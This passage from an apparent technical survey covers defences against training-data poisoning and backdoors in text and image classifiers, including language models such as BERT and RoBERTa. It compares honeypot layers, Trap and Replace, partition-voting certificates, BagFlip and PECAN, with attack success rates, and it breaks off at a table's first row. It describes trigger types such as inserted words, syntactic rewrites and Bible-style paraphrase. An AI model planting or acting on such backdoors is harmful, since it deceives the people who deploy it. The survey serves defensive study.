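On TREC, the defence succeeded only when the weak model had practised with the right type of trigger, but on SST-2 this practice raised the ASR for syntactic rewrites. Graf and colleagues suggest that what a weak model learns from one trigger doesn't always transfer to another of the same type. The experiments used practice triggers of every type the attacker used, so the last column is a better guide to what might happen with an unexpected type.

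The most worrying result comes from a repeat experiment, in which DPoE's ASR for syntactic rewrites on SST-2 was 90.6%, compared with 23.03% in the original. Both experiments used BERT and poisoned 20% of the data, and two of the three researchers who ran the repeat had helped to develop DPoE. For inserted words and an inserted sentence, the repeat gave ASRs of 9.3% and 12.5%, close to the original figures. One would expect a large difference for only one trigger if small changes in training decide which model learns the trigger first. The method of choosing settings may also have missed the failure.

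### A honeypot on the lower layers

*Setting the Trap* places the weak model inside the main one. It starts from an experiment on SST-2 in which the researchers froze RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier on each layer's output. Classifiers on the lower layers quickly learned both a word trigger and the Bible style but did badly on clean reviews. Lower layers mostly carry information about words, phrases and syntax, while the meaning needed to judge a review appears in higher layers.

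In experiments on text, Anti-Backdoor Learning failed, with attack success rates between 67% and 91%, because at most 16% of the examples it isolated were poisoned. The whole network learned the trigger late, but a classifier using only the first layer learned it early. This helps to explain how a weak companion can work even if the full model learns its real task first.

The honeypot is such a classifier. It consists of one Transformer layer and an output layer, and reads the output of the main model's first layer. Its training uses the generalised cross-entropy loss

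(1 − f^q) / q

where f is the probability the honeypot gives to the label and q is 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by f^q. An example at f = 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, while one at f = 0.04 gets only 0.2. The honeypot therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy, which are mostly the poisoned ones.

After one epoch of training for the honeypot alone, the main model starts to train. For each example, the method computes

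W = honeypot's loss / main model's average loss over the last 100 steps

and leaves the example out of the main model's training if W is below 0.1. If the main model's average loss is 0.69 and the honeypot gives a poisoned label 0.99, the honeypot's loss is 0.01 and W is about 0.015, so the main model skips that example. Unlike DPoE, the honeypot needs no product of predictions.

The table compares it on SST-2 with the researchers' own run of Zhu and colleagues' restricted training.

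| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, restricted training | ASR, honeypot | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100% | 16.35% | 6.56% | 94.61% | 93.71% |
| Sentence | 100% | 52.15% | 7.71% | 94.38% | 92.39% |
| Bible style | 100% | 60.52% | 20.87% | 93.92% | 93.15% |
| Syntactic | 100% | 59.11% | 22.90% | 94.49% | 93.34% |

The style and syntactic results are below the background rates that Cui and colleagues measured with a different model, so there may have been little left of either backdoor. Results were similar on IMDB and on a set of offensive tweets. The honeypot also limited attacks designed to make a sentence trigger harder for it to learn. Three such attacks had ASRs of 7.56%, 18.31% and 10.23%, and a combination of all three reached 24.90%.

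*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists the honeypot as effective against all four trigger types. The method has had less testing on images. On CIFAR-10 with a pretrained VGG-16 network, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.81% for a white square and 10.81% for a black line, but both are simple local triggers.

### Trap and Replace: retraining the part that learned the trigger

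Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, confine the backdoor to a small part of an image network, then replace that part. They divide the network into a large stem, which extracts features, and a small classification head. A temporary second head tries to reconstruct the original image from the stem's output. The procedure has two stages:

1. Train all three parts on the poisoned data, minimising the classification error plus ten times the reconstruction error.
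2. Discard both heads, freeze the stem and train a new classification head from random weights on clean images.

Reconstruction requires the stem to preserve what is in the picture. A stem that turned every triggered car into something resembling an aeroplane would lose the information needed to redraw the car. The classification head doesn't have to preserve that information, so it can learn to link the trigger to the target label.

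Both stages were necessary. Against an almost invisible pattern on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 0.72% with both stages, 99.99% without the reconstruction task, and 99.96% when the old classification head was kept.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.95% to 4.75%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 88.54% to 82.93%. Accuracy fell much less on German traffic signs, from 96.38% to 95.23%, while the ASR fell from 97.94% to 1.41%. The defence also resisted an attack designed to plant the backdoor in earlier layers, with an ASR of 4.56% in one version.

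The defence's main drawback is that it needs clean data. The CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 clean images, or 5% of the training set. Clean accuracy against the nearly invisible pattern was still 83.31% with 1,250 clean images, but only 72.00% with 250. Even when the training set isn't poisoned, the defence lowers accuracy from 89.81% to 83.87%.

### How weak should the weak part be?

The part that absorbs the trigger needs enough capacity to learn it. In Trap and Replace, a single-layer head was too small, and the backdoor stayed in the stem. A five-layer head absorbed the backdoor but was too large to retrain well on 2,500 images.

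| Layers in the head | ASR, blended pattern | ASR, nearly invisible pattern | ASR, watermark | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.41% | 99.99% | 99.63% | 87.5–88.0% |
| 3 | 10.59% | 0.74% | 12.66% | 80.0–84.0% |
| 5 | 3.01% | 0.37% | 13.83% | 73.5–77.4% |

The layer from which the honeypot takes its input matters more than the honeypot's size. The ASR of a word trigger stayed below 10% when the honeypot took its input from any layer from 0 to 3, but rose noticeably at layers 4 to 6, where clean examples also become easier to classify. In NPoE, adding layers to the trigger-only models slightly lowered the ASR. Graf and colleagues think a deeper model catches more of the trigger, and that rare words may need fewer layers than syntactic rewrites.

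The length of the honeypot's head start also matters. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 100% when the honeypot trained for only 100 or 200 steps before the main model started, and 8.64% when it trained for 400. Skipping poisoned examples later doesn't remove a rule that the main model has already learned.

### Real features that the weak model also learns

A weak model can learn useful features as well as triggers. For example, "dull" usually signals a negative review, and a main model that gets little training on such reviews may judge them less accurately. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, the weak companion lowered the main model's ordinary accuracy on MNLI from 84.52% to 81.35%. Adding back the usual training loss recovered about two points but lost roughly half of the improvement on the misleading pairs.

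The honeypot's threshold involves the same trade-off. At a threshold of 0.1, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 93.71% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 6.52%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 excluded so many clean examples that accuracy fell to 67.10%. The ASR rose to 30.28%, perhaps because the main model made more ordinary mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 let some poisoned examples through and raised the ASR to 34.57%.

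DPoE largely avoided this loss of accuracy on its three datasets. Trained on clean data with R-Drop, it scored 91.76% on SST-2, compared with 91.16% for ordinary training, and was within 0.2 points of ordinary training on AG News. These tasks may have enough difficult examples for the main model to learn from. The result may not hold for a task in which simple words are enough to classify most examples.

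The extra model also adds computing time. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which applies the technique to accidental shortcuts, notes the overhead of keeping a separate bias model. NPoE with four weak models takes about twice as long to train as an undefended BERT.

### Backdoors that are not simple shortcuts

All these defences assume that a weak model can learn the attacker's rule. That is plausible when the output is a single label, but a backdoor can also produce behaviour that a weak model cannot imitate. Two studies examined language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining to make the models switch language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the backdoors work through the model's normal language machinery instead of a separate mechanism. *Language-Switching Triggers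 Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) concluded that such a backdoor requires the model to have already learned the target language.

A shallow companion might recognise the trigger phrase but be unable to predict the French text that follows, which would leave much of the error signal for the main model. In the second study, simple language-identification classifiers also failed to detect the trigger's effect in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. This is weaker evidence against a honeypot, because the classifiers tested for signs of a language, not for the trigger.

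### Does the main model really stay ignorant of the trigger?

A low ASR shows that the main model doesn't act on the trigger, but the model may still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained simple classifiers to detect accidental shortcuts from a model's internal representations. They scored how easily the classifiers could extract one such shortcut, word overlap. The score was 3.2 after ordinary training and between 3.6 and 4.0 after training with a product of experts, so the shortcut was easier to extract from the models that relied on it less in their answers.

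This may not apply to backdoors. The main model has to detect word overlap to correct a companion that often errs because of it, whereas little in a poisoned dataset would train it to detect "cf". But if some trace of the trigger remains, further training on poisoned data could quickly restore the backdoor, as it did with repaired adapters.

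## How does dividing the training data among voting models limit an attacker?

In a partition ensemble, one poisoned example can change at most one vote. This gives a proven limit on what an attacker can achieve, whatever the trigger is, which the other defences described so far do not offer. But each voting model has little data to learn from, and the proof tends to cover only a small number of poisoned examples, often around ten of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

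### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the basic method:

1. Choose a number of parts, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. Divide that number by k and use the remainder to pick the example's part.
3. Train one base classifier on each part.
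4. Run each new input through all k classifiers and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the defender assigned examples to the parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one image at the top of the list would shift every later image into a different part and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable. Levine and Feizi sorted the images in each part and fixed the random seed so that the same part always produces the same model.

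### Why one example changes at most one vote

Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes r training examples in total. Each example belongs to exactly one part, so at most r parts change. The models trained on the other parts vote as they would have without the attack. At most r votes can therefore change, even if the attacker knows the hash and chooses which parts to poison.

The most damaging change takes a vote from the winning class c and gives it to a rival c′, which narrows the gap between them by 2. After r such changes, the gap is still at least

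n_c − n_c′ − 2r

where n_c and n_c′ are the original numbers of votes. The winner stays ahead if this is at least 0 and c wins ties against c′, or at least 1 and c loses them. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

radius = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋

The maximum is over all rival classes, t is 1 for a rival that wins ties and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 34 of 50 models label a picture "cat", 10 label it "dog" and 6 choose other classes. The gap is 24, so the radius is 12. Twelve changes could bring the vote to 22 each, and "cat" would win the tie. If "dog" won ties instead, the radius would be 11, because (34 − 11) / 2 is 11.5, which rounds down to 11. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only k/2, or 25 here.

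Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one, which the hash may assign to a different part. A radius of 12 therefore covers 12 inserted images but only 6 altered ones.

The proof also works in reverse, so a defender who has only the poisoned dataset can count the votes and conclude that the clean dataset would have given the same answer, as long as the attacker made no more changes than the radius. But the defender has to guess how many changes the attacker made, and the clean dataset's answer may also be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as a given attack size. The proof compares two training sets on the same input, so the effect of adding a trigger to that input has to be analysed separately.

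### More votes from weaker models

A larger k raises the highest possible radius but leaves each model with fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The median radius in the table is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius |
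|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |

Voting makes up for many of the individual models' errors. With 3,000 parts, the MNIST models were right only half the time, but the ensemble was right 93% of the time, presumably because the wrong votes were spread over nine other digits. Photographs are much harder to learn from a few dozen examples. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was wrong more often than right even without an attack, so it has no median radius. Accuracy can also drop abruptly on tasks with many classes. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, going from 50 parts to 100 cut clean accuracy from 89.20% to 55.90%.

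The best number of parts depends on how many changes the defender expects, which the median does not show. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reported that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 10 changes was 46.44% with 50 parts and 44.31% with 250. Against 20 changes, it was 19.36% with 50 parts and 34.01% with 250. Preparing for the larger attack by using 250 parts lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points.

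These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because they are calculated as if the attacker could poison different examples for every test image. A real attacker has to choose one set of parts to poison, and the models most worth corrupting differ from image to image. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single poisoned dataset could change. The difference can be small. With 50 parts and one change on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that counting this way raised the guaranteed accuracy from 67.85% to 68.79%.

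### Random subsamples instead of fixed parts

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved a similar guarantee for bagging, an older technique that trains each model on a random subsample of the data. An example can end up in several subsamples or in none, so a poisoned example may reach more than one model. But if the subsamples are small, most of them contain no poisoned examples.

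Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on a random subsample votes for the leading class, and p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up. There are n training examples and m draws per subsample. Leaving out tiny rounding terms, an attacker who alters r examples cannot change the ensemble's answer if

(1 − r/n)^m > 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2

The left side is the probability that a subsample misses all the altered examples. With 50,000 images, subsamples of 1,000 and the vote shares from the earlier example (68% and 20%), the condition holds for up to 13 altered images, compared with 6 for Deep Partition Aggregation at the same vote shares. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn.

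Training a model on every possible subsample is impractical, so the defender estimates p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of models. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 and used statistical bounds with a small chance of error. At a confidence level of 99.9%, a vote of 34 to 10 among 50 models would be too uncertain to guarantee anything. Wang and colleagues add that the chance of a false guarantee grows as a service classifies more inputs.

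On MNIST, the two methods perform about equally well. Against 100 poisoned examples, certified accuracy was 91.1% with bagging and 92.11% with 1,200 fixed parts. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report higher certified accuracy with fixed parts than with bagging, at more than 46% versus less than 40% for 10 poisoned images, and about 34% versus less than 25% for 20. The comparison is fair for inserted images but less clear for altered ones. Deep Partition Aggregation, which uses fixed parts, counts 10 alterations as 20 changes, so its accuracy for 10 altered images is about 34%, which may be no better than bagging's.

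### Overlapping parts and a second round of voting

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation gives each example to several models according to a fixed plan. With k = 50 and an overlap of d = 32, it hashes the data into 1,600 buckets and trains 1,600 models on 32 buckets each. Each model still sees a fiftieth of the data, but each example reaches 32 models instead of one.

The advantage comes from a less pessimistic proof. With separate parts, the defender has to assume that each poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. With overlapping parts, the defender can check how the 32 models that share a bucket actually vote. Those that already vote for the runner-up can do no further damage. Poisoning one bucket therefore reduces the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, by at most

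(1/k) × (1 + a − b)

where a and b are the shares of those 32 models that vote for the winner and the runner-up. The older proof has to use 2/k. If every bucket's models split 68% to 20%, the reduction is 1.48/k, and the radius in the example rises from 12 to 16. The real gain is smaller because the attacker can target the buckets where a − b is largest.

In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) use the votes for other classes. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose five of the six models that chose neither "cat" nor "dog" prefer "cat". The second-round result is then 39 to 11, and more than 14 votes would have to change for "dog" to win.

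The attacker also has new options. They can push two other classes ahead of "cat" in the first round, which eliminates it, or get a different rival into the second round and make that rival win. The certificate calculates how many changes each route would need and uses the smallest number.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested a simpler improvement, in which they trained d models on each part with different random seeds and averaged their scores before the vote. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

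| Method | Parts (k) | Models trained | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 50 | 50 | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| Overlapping parts | 50 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Overlapping parts, run-off | 50 | 1,600 | 52.55% | 21.97% |
| Averaged models, run-off | 50 | 800 | 52.71% | 27.47% |
| Averaged models, run-off | 50 | 1,600 | 61.51% | 47.61% |
| Separate parts | 250 | 250 | 44.31% | 34.01% |
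| Overlapping parts | 250 | 4,000 | 46.52% | 37.56% |
| Overlapping parts, run-off | 250 | 4,000 | 48.33% | 40.71% |
| Averaged models, run-off | 250 | 4,000 | 46.88% | 39.50% |

Most of the gains are a few points, but in the fifth row, doubling the number of averaged models raised certified accuracy against 20 changes from 27.47% to 47.61%. The run-off can't explain this, because Rezaei and colleagues credit it with at most 3.70 points over the averaged models alone on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, the same doubling added less than half a point. Since the large gain appears in only one setting, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

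The run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy because it includes votes from models that misclassified the input in the first round. It helps most against larger attacks.

### What the ensemble costs

Deep Partition Aggregation gives each training example to only one model, so k models together process as many examples per pass as a single model would. Each model adds some fixed overhead, however. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 models took 1.49 minutes each with 50 parts and 0.30 minutes each with 1,000, or about 75 minutes and five hours in total on one graphics card. The models can also train in parallel.

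Overlap multiplies the training time by d. With 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train separate models and 47.3 hours to train overlapping ones with d = 16. The run-off requires no extra training. Against attacks of 15 or more changes, the run-off with 50 separate parts gave higher certified accuracy than overlapping parts with d = 32, and it needed one thirty-second of the training.

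The defender must also store every model and run each one on every input at test time. This is manageable for small image classifiers but would be a serious obstacle for large language models.

### How far could any defence go?

All these methods work better if the base models can learn from fewer examples. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that a similar limit applies to every possible defence. If even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Beyond that number, a random sample of n examples will usually contain at least one poisoned example.

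They proved this for three simplified tasks. In one, k kinds of input are matched one-to-one with k labels. A learner can't infer the label for a kind that isn't in its training data, so it needs on the order of k examples. An attacker can swap the labels of two kinds by changing about 2N/k examples. The result looks exactly like honest data from a task in which those two labels are the other way round, so no learner can detect the swap.

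If the conjecture is true in general, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible method. A defender can divide N examples into N/n parts of n examples each. If the winner leads by 48% of the votes, the radius is about 0.24 × N/n, which is within a constant factor of the limit. In practice, that factor could still be the difference between tolerating 10 poisoned images and tolerating 100.

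The conjecture is about changing the answer on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the strength of attacks on many inputs at once, because poisoned examples that work for one input may not work for another. This objection seems weaker for backdoors, where the same poisoned examples are meant to work on every input that contains the trigger.

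Anything that helps a model learn from less data should also make the vote harder to attack. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the base models with more varied alterations of the images, such as changes of colour and angle. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the defender could split the data into twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the number of training-data changes the ensemble tolerated at similar certified accuracy. On traffic signs, the number of tolerated changes more than tripled.

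A pretrained network helps much more. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) applied bagging to CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. Each base model was a single new layer on top of the frozen network. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% for models trained from scratch to 90.7%, and the average radius of correctly classified images from 20.7 to 359.

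On STL10, a dataset with 5,000 training images, training only the new layers took 141 seconds, while retraining the whole network for every model took 1,860 seconds. The saved models took up 21.5 megabytes instead of 338 gigabytes, and accuracy was almost the same.

However, the guarantee covers only the labelled images. Liu and colleagues assume that CLIP itself is clean, although its training data came from the public internet. If the pretrained network contains a backdoor, all the base models share it, so the vote gives no protection.

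An even simpler method, nearest-neighbour voting, had a larger average radius on CIFAR-10 with the same network, at 929.4, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 86.5%. In this method, the training images most similar to the new input vote with their labels. A poisoned image can replace only one of those neighbours, whereas in bagging it can corrupt several models.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

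Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned examples that each model trains on, but not their share of its training data. Suppose an attacker inserts 500 poisoned images, which make up 1% of a dataset of 50,000, and the defender splits the dataset into 250 parts. Each model trains on 200 images, of which about 2 are poisoned. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand at most 125 poisoned images, so the guarantee doesn't cover this attack.

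More parts would raise the limit, but the models would soon have too little data. To cover a share p of N examples, the defender needs pN to be no more than k/2. Each part can then contain at most

N/k ≤ 1/(2p)

examples, however large the dataset is. That allows 500 examples per model if 0.1% of the data is poisoned, 50 at 1% and only 5 at 10%. At 1%, the CIFAR-10 defender would need 1,000 parts and a unanimous vote, yet models trained on 50 images each were right only 23.20% of the time.

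The defender would need at least 1,384 models, each trained on about five sentences, to defend against the 692 poisoned sentences in the film-review example. The strict requirement is twice as many models, because that attacker altered existing sentences and each alteration counts twice.

More data therefore helps only if the attacker's contribution does not grow with it. If the attacker can place 500 examples in a dataset of ten million, the defender can train 10,000 models on 1,000 examples each, and a unanimous vote has a radius of 5,000 examples. Manoj and Blum showed that a single model that fits all its training data gets no such benefit.

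An attack that exceeds the radius may still fail, because two poisoned images may be too few to teach a model the trigger. If each model needed ten, 500 poisoned images could corrupt at most 50 of the 250 models, even if the attacker concentrated them in the right parts. Lelle's experiments with adapters suggest that such thresholds can exist. But each voting model has fewer clean examples to counteract the poison, so the threshold might be lower. The certificate does not rely on this extra protection, and a defender would have to measure it separately for each trigger.

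### Counting how much poison each model can withstand

The standard certificate assumes that a single poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate, for each model, how many labels an attacker would have to change to make it vote for each of the other classes. They then find the smallest combination of changes that would overturn the majority.

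Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and the winner also wins ties. The attacker has to change four votes. The standard radius is therefore 3, because it assumes that one changed label can flip a vote. If changing each vote takes 30 changed labels, the attacker needs 120, and the radius is 119.

The calculation is difficult for ordinary neural networks, so most of the experiments use infinitely wide ones, which are equivalent to a simpler kind of model. With two classes and very strong regularisation, the prediction is just the sign of

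Σ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ)

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the label of training example i, and Q measures its similarity to the new input x. In effect, every training example votes with its own label, and similar examples count for more. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the result until the sign changes, which makes the exact number easy to find.

For a related model on CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 changed labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees may not require many parts.

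This conclusion depends on the type of model. Levine and Feizi had already built a version of their method for attackers who can change only labels. In that version, every model may learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, its median radius on CIFAR-10 was 392, well above 219, and its clean accuracy was 89.02%. So the new results show that heavily regularised models gain little from splitting the training data, but they don't show that a few parts are always best.

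Both label-only methods also fail to cover most backdoors, because an attacker who plants a trigger usually has to change the training inputs as well as the labels. Results for infinitely wide networks hold only approximately for real ones. The strong regularisation can also lower clean accuracy, as it did in the capacity defences.

### Data that is hard to divide

Voting can protect other kinds of data, provided that changing one item can't move another item into a different part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links. For example, the nodes might be scientific papers and the links citations, with the task of predicting each paper's topic. The attacker may change topic labels, add or remove citations, or both. The defender assumes that the nodes' features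 are clean and uses a hash of them to divide the labels, the links or both among the parts.

Simply dividing the data works badly for graphs, which often have few labels and links. On the citation dataset Cora-ML, 281 parts left an average of four labelled papers in each to cover seven topics. Even with 80 parts, clean accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one model trained on everything. Dividing the citations into more than 50 parts left almost no connections within each. Changes to citations cannot affect a model that ignores them, so an ensemble is only worth using if it is more accurate than such a model.

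Gosch and colleagues therefore fill in the missing data separately within each part. A paper without a label can get one from the papers it is linked to, or from a first model trained on that part. They can also use the same kind of model to add links between papers that probably share a topic. Since no information passes between parts, a poisoned label or link still affects only one vote. This typically brought clean accuracy back to between 70% and 80%, with much higher certified accuracy than dividing the data alone. But the method relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class, and generating the extra links takes too much computation on large graphs.

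## Do voting guarantees cover an attacker who also alters the test input?

A partition certificate covers poisoned training data, but not the trigger that a backdoor attacker also adds to the test input. Several methods extend the guarantee to the trigger, but they all have to assume that the trigger is small, and they usually lose a lot of accuracy.

### The two steps of a backdoor guarantee

Write f(D, x) for the answer that an ensemble trained on dataset D gives to input x. Let D′ be the poisoned version of D, and x′ the version of x with the trigger. The owner wants the attack to make no difference, so that

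f(D′, x′) = f(D, x)

This is true if two conditions hold:

- **Poisoning step:** f(D′, x′) = f(D, x′). The poisoned examples do not change the answer to the triggered input.
- **Trigger step:** f(D, x′) = f(D, x). The trigger does not change the answer of an ensemble trained on clean data.

A partition certificate can cover the poisoning step even when the input contains a trigger, because the defender can count the votes on that input when it arrives and calculate the radius as usual. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, and can refuse to classify inputs with a small radius.

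Votes on clean inputs can't provide the same guarantee in advance, because a trigger can shrink the winner's lead. The earlier photograph had 34 votes for "cat", 10 for "dog" and a radius of 12. If the attacker covers part of the cat with a patch, the vote might become 27 to 20, with a radius of 3, even if all 50 models had clean training data. Four poisoned images could then be enough to make "dog" win, although the certificate for the clean photograph covered up to 12.

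Applying the trigger can also change a model's prediction without any poisoning. For example, Shen and colleagues' clean BERT model gave the attacker's label to about four in five negative reviews rewritten in the style of the Bible. If an ensemble misclassified the rewrites at the same rate, the attack success rate (ASR) would be about 80% even if every partition certificate were correct.

### Why researchers disagree about partition ensembles

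*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) lists Deep Partition Aggregation and bagging among the methods that give effective certificates against poisoning but cannot handle backdoors. It defines backdoor robustness as the full requirement above, which compares the prediction on a triggered input after poisoned training with the prediction on a clean input after clean training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) also requires a backdoor certificate to cover the trigger at test time.

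Other researchers count voting as a certified defence against backdoors. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the majority vote as the key idea behind the best certified defences against both data poisoning and backdoors. Liu and colleagues, who applied bagging to CLIP, also count voting as such a defence. They require only that a limited number of changes to the training data cannot alter the label of a given test input. If that input already contains the trigger, this guarantee covers the poisoning step of a backdoor attack.

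The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics. The narrower definition is reasonable for measuring what the attacker gains from poisoning, since a rewrite that fools a clean model needs no backdoor. But the owner of a spam filter wants the spam stopped whether or not it relies on a backdoor, and would probably expect "certified against backdoors" to mean the full requirement.

### BagFlip: adding noise to the training data and the input

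BagFlip uses random noise to cover both poisoned training data and an altered test input. It draws a random subsample of the training data, as in bagging, and changes some pixels in each image to random values. It trains a model on the result, adds the same kind of noise to the test image and records the model's answer. In the experiments, this process is repeated with 1,000 models, whose answers are put to a vote. The proof assumes that the attacker changes at most s pixels in each poisoned image and at most s in the test image.

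Noise helps because a noisy clean image can look exactly like a noisy triggered one. Suppose every pixel is black or white, the trigger flips one pixel, and the noise then flips each pixel with probability 0.2. After the noise is added, that pixel has the trigger's value 20% of the time in a clean image and 80% of the time in a triggered one.

Suppose 95% of the models label the noisy clean image correctly. In the worst case, every wrong answer occurs when the noisy pixel has the trigger's value. That value is four times as likely when the trigger is present, so the share of wrong answers can rise from 5% to at most 20%, and the correct label still wins the vote.

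A trigger that flips just two pixels breaks this guarantee. After noise is added, both pixels match the trigger 4% of the time in a clean image and 64% of the time in a triggered one. The share of wrong answers could therefore rise from 5% to 65%. More noise would help, but it would also make the images harder to classify. This example leaves out the poisoned training images, which reduce the margin further.

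The published backdoor results are for changes to a single pixel. On the digits 0 and 1, BagFlip classified 99.6% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 98.4% with no poisoned training data and 84.6% with 3% poisoned. On CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and birds, accuracy was only 71.7%, and certified accuracy was 41.0% with no poisoned data and 29.2% with 0.2% poisoned. Most of the loss on the photographs came before any poisoning, so the trigger was harder to guarantee against than the poisoned data.

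BagFlip's certified radius was almost zero on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on EMBER, a large malware dataset. Its guarantee is also statistical, like that of ordinary bagging, and the defender has to retrain the models after a fixed number of predictions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure ASR for BagFlip. They left it out of their later attack experiments on images because the patches were far larger than its guarantee could cover.

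### PECAN: checking each vote before counting it

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, avoid the noise by combining Deep Partition Aggregation with an existing type of proof. Researchers had already developed methods to prove that no small change to an input can alter a particular network's answer. PECAN works as follows:

1. Divide the training data with a hash and train one model on each part.
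2. For each new input, try to prove that no trigger within the size limit could change each model's answer.
3. Count a model's vote as certified if the proof succeeds, and as an abstention if it fails.
4. Assume that every abstaining model might vote for the runner-up.

With N₁ certified votes for the winner, N₂ for the runner-up and N₃ abstentions, the certified radius is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

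where t accounts for ties as before. If there are no abstentions, this is the ordinary partition certificate.

Suppose the proof for the clean photograph of the cat succeeds for 28 of the 34 "cat" votes, 8 of the 10 "dog" votes and 5 of the 6 others, so 9 models abstain. The radius is (28 − 8 − 9)/2 = 5.5, which rounds down to 5, compared with 12 for partitioning alone. If only 20 of the "cat" votes had a proof, 17 models would abstain and the result would be negative, so PECAN could guarantee nothing, even with clean training data.

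This certificate does allow a guarantee in advance. If a clean image has a radius of 5, no trigger within the size limit can change the answer, provided that the attacker made no more than five changes to the training data. The certificate also works on a triggered image as it arrives. The clean image is as close to the triggered image as the triggered image is to it, so the same calculation shows what the clean ensemble would have answered for the clean image. In both cases the defender has to guess how large the trigger is and how much data the attacker changed.

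PECAN gives stronger guarantees than BagFlip against single-pixel triggers. On MNIST, the researchers used 3,000 parts to match BagFlip's accuracy on clean digits, and PECAN then had higher certified accuracy at every level of poisoning they tested. PECAN also needs no statistical estimate, so the defender can keep using the same models.

### How often did attacks succeed against voting ensembles?

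Zhang and colleagues attacked PECAN and plain partitioning on three datasets. They added square patches to 0.2% of the training images. In the malware dataset, they changed three of 2,351 software features in 0.1% of the training examples to make malware look harmless. Each ensemble gave no answer when its radius was too small to cover the attack. Such cases count neither as correct answers nor as successful attacks.

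| Dataset and defence | ASR | Correct, with trigger | Refused, with trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes and birds, none | 95.54% | 4.46% | – | 89.74% |
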